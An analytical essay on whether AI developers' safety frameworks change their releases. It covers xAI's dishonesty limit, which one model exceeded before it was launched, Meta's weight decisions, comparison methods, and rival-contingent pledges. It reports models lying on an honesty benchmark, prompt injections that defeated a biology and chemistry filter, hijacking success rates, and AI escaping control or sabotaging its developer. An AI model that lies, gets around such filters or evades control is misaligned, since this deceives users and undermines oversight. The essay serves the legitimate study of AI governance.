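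The second argument is reasonable for misuse. Grok Code Fast 1 solved 22.5% of the tasks on a hacking benchmark, compared with 43% for Grok 4. But xAI had adopted the MASK limit to address loss of control, and a coding agent can edit files and run commands, so its honesty matters too. The sentence that set the limit also contained no exception for coding models.

About a month later, The Information reported that xAI had violated its own policy. It credited the discovery to AI Lab Watch, a watchdog run by Zach Stein-Perlman, who accused xAI of trying to break the policy "quietly". xAI had published the 71.9% figure but did not mention the policy's 50% limit in the card.

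This is the clearest case of ratification in xAI's record. The company ran the test, the model failed by more than 20 percentage points, and the company launched it anyway. MASK may be a poor measure of loss of control, since lying in a role-play about a zoo has little to do with escaping human oversight. If so, the policy contained a limit that xAI did not think worth enforcing.

The order of events also made the limit hard to enforce. xAI wrote in its launch announcement that it had released the model the week before under the codename "sonic", then deployed several new checkpoints in response to feedback. Enforcing the limit at the announcement would have meant withdrawing a model that people were already using.

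A second model, Grok 4 Fast, exceeded the policy's limit only when it answered without reasoning. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes skipping reasoning as an option for getting faster answers. According to Microsoft's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, the model's dishonesty rate was 47% with reasoning and 63% without it. An analyst who used only the 47% figure would count Grok 4 Fast as complying with the policy.

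### From a 50% limit to a "release indicator"

The table lists xAI's MASK results from July 2025 to August 2026.

| Model | Policy in force | Limit | Dishonesty rate | Version of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | Draft only | None | 43% | Original |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | August 2025 | Below 50% | 71.9% | Original |
| Grok 4 Fast | August 2025 | Below 50% | 47% with reasoning, 63% without | Original |
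| Grok 4.1 | August 2025 | Below 50% | 49% with reasoning, 46% without | Original |
| Grok 4.20 | December 2025 | Below 50% | 27% | Modified |
| Grok 4.5 | June 2026 | None found | 0.67% | Obvious role-play not counted as lying |
| Grok 4.6 | June 2026 | None found | 1.90% | Obvious role-play not counted as lying |

xAI changed the test twice, so the last three rows can't be compared with the first four. The apparent improvement after a bad start may therefore not mean that the policy worked.

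The best evidence for an effect is Grok 4.1. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), dated 17 November, reports that the company trained the model to be honest and that this reduced lying. After releasing two models that exceeded its limit, xAI brought both modes of Grok 4.1 below it, as a developer that took the limit seriously would.

The evidence is still thin. Both modes of Grok 4.1 were more dishonest than Grok 4, which xAI released before it had a policy. The 49% result is also too close to the limit to be sure the model met it. MASK has 1,000 questions, so the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, and the true rate could be from 46% to 52%.

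xAI's filter for Grok 4.1 missed 3% of restricted biology questions and none of the chemistry questions, which is within the other limit of 1 in 20. When xAI added prompt injections, which are instructions meant to trick the filter, it missed 20% of the biology questions and 12% of the chemistry questions. The policy did not specify whether the limit applied to such attacks, so it is unclear whether Grok 4.1 met it.

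xAI also disclosed a mistake in the Grok 4.1 card. Its earlier refusal tests were supposed to cover several languages, but it had run them only in English. Grok Code Fast 1 had answered 0% of harmful requests on the faulty test, and Grok 4.1 answered 5% to 7% on the corrected one. Someone comparing the two cards might conclude that xAI's safeguards had become weaker, when the difference could come entirely from the added languages.

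On 30 December, two days before California's SB 53 took effect, xAI replaced its August policy with a new framework that it said complied with the law. The new framework (xAI, 2025) kept both numerical limits but adopted the law's definition of a catastrophe. The August policy had focused on events with more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, while the new one counted events that killed or seriously injured more than 50 people, a change that almost certainly came from the law.

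The December framework also allows a release if its expected benefits outweigh the risks identified by a benchmark. xAI could have used this clause to justify releasing a model like Grok Code Fast 1, so a company can exceed one of these limits and still argue that it followed its framework.

Grok 4.20's results improved where the framework set a limit and got worse in some areas where it did not. xAI reported a dishonesty rate of 27%. But the model carried out 30% of malicious tasks on AgentHarm, a benchmark for misuse of AI agents, compared with 14% for Grok 4.1 with reasoning. Attempts to hijack the model succeeded 33% of the time, up from 5%. We might expect this pattern if the framework had led xAI to concentrate on the results it had promised to control.

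xAI offered a simpler explanation for part of the pattern. It thought Grok 4.20 might be more honest because it was better at following instructions, and said the same improvement made the model more vulnerable to instructions that encourage misuse. If so, a change in ability could have moved both kinds of result, and the framework may have had little to do with either.

In mid-2026, xAI revised its framework again, drawing on the European Union's Code of Practice. xAI (2026) made evaluations "a precondition for release of our models for public use", which is a stronger promise than any in its earlier policies. But its sections on assessing and accepting risk no longer include either numerical limit. They refer to risk tiers and acceptance criteria without giving the scores that define them, which makes it harder for outsiders to check whether xAI gates its releases as promised.

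The new framework took effect on 30 June, eight days before the launch of Grok 4.5. *Model Drop* (2026), written the day after the launch, noted that xAI had published model cards for Grok 4 and 4.1 but not yet for 4.5. Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, also criticised the company for releasing the model without safety documentation. Both were right at the time. The first version of SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) is dated 14 July, six days after the 8 July launch, or five days after if the public launch was on 9 July, as Park reports. An analyst should code the card as late rather than missing.

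SpaceXAI revised the card within a week. In the first version, it wrote that it had run two multiple-choice tests of dangerous biological and chemical knowledge with its safeguards on. In the revision, dated 20 July, it wrote that the tests in that section ran without safeguards unless stated otherwise, but it reported the same scores. Whether the safeguards were on matters because they can hide what a model can do. SpaceXAI also replaced the misleading 0.0% for Claude Opus 4.8 on CyberGym with Anthropic's own figure.

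The revised card describes the MASK result as "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". SpaceXAI no longer counted an answer as a lie if the model was obviously playing a role. This correction is sensible, since playing a role isn't lying, but it means we can't tell from the 0.67% whether Grok 4.5 is more honest than Grok 4. SpaceXAI could settle this by regrading Grok 4's old answers.

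SpaceXAI came closest to stating a risk decision with Grok 4.6. In the *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026), dated 12 August, the company concluded that the model's dangerous biological and chemical knowledge was below the safety thresholds in its framework. It also gave outside evaluators a version without restrictions and said they corroborated its results on hacking ability. A lenient coder could move the release from "tests without a decision" to "tests with a decision" for biology. But the June framework gives no score for these thresholds, so readers have to trust that the model was below them. The dishonesty rate nearly tripled from Grok 4.5 to 4.6, though from a very low level, and no published limit required SpaceXAI to respond.

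xAI's published documentation clearly improved after July 2025. It went from no safety report for a flagship to long cards with many results, though Grok 4.5's card was still late. There is much less evidence that its policies changed what it released. The only launch that clearly tested a numerical limit went ahead despite exceeding it.

### Meta's Llama 4 and Muse Spark

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 as an open-weight model. Its model card described tests related to chemical and biological weapons but gave no risk level for them. A year later, Meta kept the weights of its new flagship, Muse Spark, closed. In its report on the model, Meta rated the chemical and biological risk as High without safeguards and moderate or lower with them. Meta's policy is not to release a model rated High, so the policy appears to have required safeguards before launch.

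However, Meta published its framework in February 2025, two months before Llama 4, so this doesn't compare Meta before and after it had one. Between the two models, the policy version, the models' abilities and the company's strategy all changed. Meta had also moved its most advanced work to a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, so its culture may have changed too.

The change of strategy is especially hard to separate from the test result. Keeping the weights closed let Meta use filters and account checks, which made it much easier to bring the risk below High. Meta may have closed the weights because of the tests, or it may have done so for commercial reasons and been able to add the safeguards as a result.

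The order of the decisions would help distinguish these explanations. In July 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it open sourced. Meta released Muse Spark many months later, which suggests that it was reconsidering open weights before it had the model's final test results. Zuckerberg gave safety as a reason, though, so general concern about risk could have influenced the strategy even if no single test did.

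Meta's later releases could provide better evidence. If it publishes the weights of models that score below High and withholds the weights of those that reach High, the test results are probably influencing access. If it keeps all its models closed, including weak ones, a commercial motive is more likely.

### GPT-4, tested for six months without a framework

A simple before-and-after comparison can be badly misleading, as OpenAI's case shows. In March 2023, nine months before publishing its first framework, OpenAI released GPT-4 after about six months of testing. Two years later, some testers reportedly had less than a week. Someone comparing only these figures would conclude that adopting a framework cut OpenAI's testing time by more than 95%.

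Hardly anyone would accept that conclusion. Between the two dates, OpenAI automated much of its testing, began releasing models more often and faced stronger competitors. But crediting xAI's policy for its longer model cards relies on the same reasoning, and other changes over the same period could also explain the longer cards. We should not trust this comparison more just because we expected its result.

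GPT-4 also shows that a developer can test seriously before it adopts a framework. OpenAI spent months testing the model without any published commitment, because it was concerned enough about the model or had enough time before a strong rival appeared. A developer like this has less room to improve, so the change will look small even if its framework is strict, while a developer that did very little testing beforehand can show a large improvement after adopting a weak framework.

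### Subtracting the change at other developers

Difference-in-differences is a standard way to estimate what would have happened anyway. It measures the change at the developer that adopted a framework, then subtracts the change over the same period in a comparison group that did not:

estimated effect = change at the adopter − change in the comparison group

The Future of Life Institute's safety index is convenient for trying this comparison because it scored many of the same companies in Winter 2025 and Summer 2026.

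| Developer | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | −0.52 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | +0.22 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | −0.55 |
| Alibaba | 0.98 | 0.87 | −0.11 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | −0.24 |
| Average of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai | 1.04 | 0.74 | −0.30 |

The three companies without a framework fell by 0.30 points on average. Subtracting this change from those at xAI and Meta gives

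xAI: −0.52 − (−0.30) = −0.22

Meta: +0.22 − (−0.30) = +0.52

xAI's score fell by 0.22 points and Meta's rose by 0.52, but neither change measures the effect of adopting a framework, because both companies already had one in Winter 2025. At most, the figures show what happened while xAI replaced one framework with another and Meta moved from Llama 4 to Muse Spark. A study of adoption would need a first score from before August 2025 for xAI and before February 2025 for Meta.

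The scores also changed for reasons unrelated to the companies' releases. The institute changed some of its indicators between the two editions. If a stricter indicator lowers every company's score equally, the subtraction removes its effect, but a new indicator about the details of frameworks would affect companies with frameworks differently from companies without them. xAI did not answer the institute's survey for the summer edition, so it lost points for information sharing, which may explain some of the fall in its score.

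Even with suitable dates, the method assumes that, without the framework, the adopter would have changed by the same amount as the comparison group. The table gives little reason to believe this, since the three comparison companies changed by very different amounts. xAI seems to have done slightly better than expected if we compare it only with DeepSeek (an estimate of +0.03), but much worse if we compare it only with Alibaba (−0.41).

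Analysts usually check this assumption by looking at whether the groups moved together over several periods before one of them adopted the policy. That is difficult with AI developers because most have released only a few flagships that were tested the same way. Collecting at least two results from before adoption is still worthwhile, because with only one, analysts can't tell whether a later improvement began with the framework or was already under way.

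Replacing the index scores with direct tests of the models would also help. One tester could run the same safeguard tests on each company's last model before adoption and its first model after. This would avoid the problems with xAI's MASK results, where the test changed along with the policy. The tester would have to do this while the older models are still available, since developers eventually retire closed models.

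DeepSeek may soon offer the best opportunity for a before-and-after comparison, when it releases its first flagship under its new framework. V4's weights remain available, so testers can run the same requests on both models. Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot could serve as the comparison group if they don't publish their own frameworks first. All four companies are Chinese and release open-weight models, so a new Chinese law or a new jailbreak would probably affect them similarly.

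## When developers affect each other's releases

A control group shows what would have happened without a treatment only if the treatment does not affect that group. AI developers break this assumption by influencing each other. Rivals without a safety framework can lead a company that has one to relax its safeguards, and a company with a framework can lead others to test more. Both effects tend to make the two groups more alike.

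### Commitments that depend on rivals

Under an April 2025 clause in its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly, and its safeguards must stay more protective than the rival's. If OpenAI keeps to that last condition, a rival's release can narrow the gap between their safeguards but not close it. Before April 2025, as Fortune (2025) noted, OpenAI had said it would not release any model above "medium" risk.

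A rival can also influence OpenAI's ordinary decisions. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already create. The three conditions don't apply to this judgement. OpenAI justified Astra's release under the ordinary standard, saying its safeguards sufficiently minimized the risk of severe harm. Outsiders can't tell whether rivals' models affected that conclusion.

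Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes the comparison with rivals in its normal test for misuse. Google reasons that if other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". This passage has none of OpenAI's three conditions. The framework also allows weaker security for a model's weights than it recommends, for example if it matches the security other developers use for similar models.

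Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta picks a "reference class" of similar models, including other companies' models, to anticipate risks and decide which safeguards might apply. A reference class of poorly protected models could lead Meta to choose weaker safeguards, although Meta does not say in its description of this process that a rival's weak safeguards would justify doing so.

Anthropic changed its approach most visibly. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection. In February 2026, the company rewrote the policy to separate what it would do regardless of competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. The 8 July version of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix of commitments that depend on competitors. The main ones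 apply to "highly capable" models, which could replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation when Anthropic has a highly capable model | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as its lead lasts |
| Competitors have one, and all can show strong safety measures | Match or exceed their risk reduction, delaying if necessary |
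| Competitors have one, and at least one lacks strong measures | No specific commitment to delay |

The appendix does not cover the case in the last row. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even in such cases, but it does not promise to. Its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons do not depend on competitors, so rivalry should affect them less than it affects a future pause.

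### Why the companies want these clauses

Anthropic describes a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. In its February announcement, Anthropic added that its tests were too ambiguous to persuade others to act, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the Anthropic employee who led the policy's revision, says that such policies were never meant to make responsible developers slow down while others carried on. METR's original 2023 proposal included an escape clause for this situation, but a company using it would have had to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling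 was no longer safe.

Safeguards can also be expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. A rival that skipped such monitoring could do about a fifth more of that work on the same chips. OpenAI was rewriting its whole framework at the time, so its clause about rivals may change too.

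The argument from marginal risk is strongest for misuse, because a criminal who can get the same help elsewhere gains little from one more model. It is much weaker for a model that might escape control or sabotage its developer, because a rival's unsafe model does not reduce the harm this would cause. Google's framework reflects this difference by listing other companies' models as a consideration for misuse, but not when judging whether safeguards are sufficient for automated AI research.

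Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute called the weakened pledges a "moving goalpost". One said that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the institute warned of a race to the bottom. The timing doesn't support blaming Anthropic for all of this, because OpenAI added its clause ten months before Anthropic's revision. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Still, anyone can confirm the reviewers' main point by reading the policies.

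These clauses show what the companies allow themselves to do, but there is much less evidence that they have used them. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". The clearest use of this reasoning comes from Apertus, a project without a framework, whose team justified parts of its release decision by noting that other open-weight models were no better. Competition can also affect releases without such a clause, since a company that fears losing customers can shorten its tests without changing its policy.

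### How frameworks influence other developers

The best-documented influence is between companies that already have frameworks. Google cites Anthropic's and OpenAI's policies in its own, and *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* notes that OpenAI cites documents from Meta and Anthropic. This means that twelve frameworks are not independent experiments, though it doesn't directly affect the comparison group. If OpenAI copied a filter from Anthropic, it might have done so even without a framework of its own.

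Published test methods are one of several things that could influence developers without a safety framework. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) describes ways to test safeguards, including attacks by outsiders, rewards for people who find flaws, and exercises between attacking and defending teams. Any developer can use these methods, but publishing them doesn't show that anyone has. Z.ai used the same CyberGym benchmark as Anthropic, but only to show its model's ability.

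European rules could turn this kind of imitation into an obligation. METR (2025) notes that companies signing the EU's Code of Practice commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework. When a leading developer improves its methods, the standard for every other signatory may rise.

Developers may also copy each other's safety training. GLM-5.2's refusals of malicious cyber requests would fit this explanation, but Z.ai may have worked out the method itself.

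Customers' expectations could push developers towards more safeguards or fewer. Microsoft compared Grok 4 unfavourably with other models it offers, which gave xAI a commercial reason to improve. But SpaceXAI later made a selling point of never switching Grok 4.5's users to a weaker model. Mistral told Axios that businesses using its open-weight models can build in the safety controls they need. Customers who want to choose their own controls may put little pressure on Mistral to add its own.

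Public criticism of Grok 4's launch may have prompted xAI to publish its policy and the missing model card, though xAI had already planned to revise its draft policy. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", but he has an interest in saying so. Of the four developers in the index without a framework, only Z.ai answered the survey. The other three may also ignore any criticism that follows.

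### What a distilled model inherits

Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, gives a lagging developer a more direct way to copy a leader. What the new model learns about a dangerous subject depends on the stronger model's answers:

- If the stronger model answers fully, the new model can inherit the ability without the safeguards, especially if those safeguards were separate filters.
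- If the stronger model refuses and the developer keeps the refusals in its training data, the new model can learn to refuse too.
- If the developer throws the refusals away, the new model learns neither the dangerous ability nor the refusal from those questions.

Kimi K3 looks most like the last case. It was weak at building exploits but, as The Decoder notes, helped with them "without pushback". If the outlet is right that Anthropic's filters kept hacking answers out of Moonshot's training data, the filters made a competitor's model less dangerous without making it more likely to refuse. A comparison of refusals would miss this effect.

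This explanation is plausible but unproven. The joint government assessment measured Kimi K3's abilities and did not establish how Moonshot trained it. The public had access to Fable 5, the model Moonshot allegedly copied, for less than three weeks in total before Kimi K3's launch. Moonshot may also simply have spent less effort on the model's hacking skills. Whatever the cause, Kimi K3.1 Pro was far better at exploiting software flaws three months later, even after Moonshot removed security data from its training.

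Distillation of the leader's model can also increase the pressure on the leader to relax its own framework. If a rival copies an ability without the safeguards and publishes the weights, attackers can use the rival's model instead, and the leader can argue that its own safeguards now prevent less harm.

### How interference changes the estimate

Suppose, as an invented example, that two developers would each take 20 days to release a finished model in a world without frameworks. One adopts a framework, and evaluation gating adds 30 days to its release. Pressure from the other developer then shortens that delay by 10 days. The other developer copies some of the tests, which adds 5 days to its own release.

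With a framework: 20 + 30 − 10 = 40 days

Without a framework: 20 + 5 = 25 days

Observed gap: 40 − 25 = 15 days

Whether the 15-day estimate is wrong, and by how much, depends on what we want to measure. Without pressure from rivals, gating would add 30 days, twice the observed gap. In the market as it is, the developer with a framework released its model after 40 days instead of 20, a delay of 20 days. The estimate is 5 days below that because of imitation. The 20-day delay already includes the 10-day reduction caused by rivalry, so that reduction doesn't make the estimate too low.

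The effect of frameworks on the whole industry includes the 5 days of imitation, so the comparison should add those days instead of subtracting them. Together, the two developers took 25 days longer than they would have if no frameworks existed, or 12.5 days per release. A law that required gating of both developers might produce a delay closer to 30 days each, because neither could cite an ungated rival as a reason to release sooner.

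The observed gap also isn't enough to work out the three numbers behind it. A gap of 15 days could mean that gating added 15 days and neither developer influenced the other, or that gating added 60, rivalry removed 40, and imitation added 5 to the other developer's time. The gap can also be an overestimate. If the developer without a framework had launched 5 days early to win customers while its rival was still testing, the gap would have been 40 − 15 = 25 days, more than the true 20.

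The table gives the likely direction for each channel and the evidence that would help measure it.

| Channel | Effect on the measured gap | Data that would help |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals weaken a framework | Narrows it | Tests of one model's safeguards before and after a comparable rival appears, and internal records of how rivals affected the decision |
| Other developers copy tests or safety training | Narrows it | Dates when they adopted each method, and refusal tests on their older open-weight models |
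| Customers' expectations | Narrows it if customers demand safeguards, widens it if they leave to avoid them | Contract terms and customers' reasons for switching |
| Public criticism | Narrows it | Changes at criticised developers compared with similar ones that escaped criticism |
| Distillation that copies abilities only | Widens the gap in safeguards | Training records and the stronger model's usage logs |
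| Distillation that copies refusals | Narrows the gap in safeguards | Unusual refusals that both models share |

Choosing a different comparison group won't easily solve the problem. The best matches are developers with similar models and customers, but they are also the most likely to influence one another. A more isolated developer would be less affected by the others but would differ from them in more ways.

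Studying a single restriction over time may therefore be more useful. Anthropic has kept the full hacking ability of its Mythos models from the general public. If someone publishes the weights of an equally capable model, the restriction will prevent much less harm. If Anthropic then lifts it soon afterwards without improving its safeguards, that would be good evidence that a rival's release had made Anthropic less cautious.
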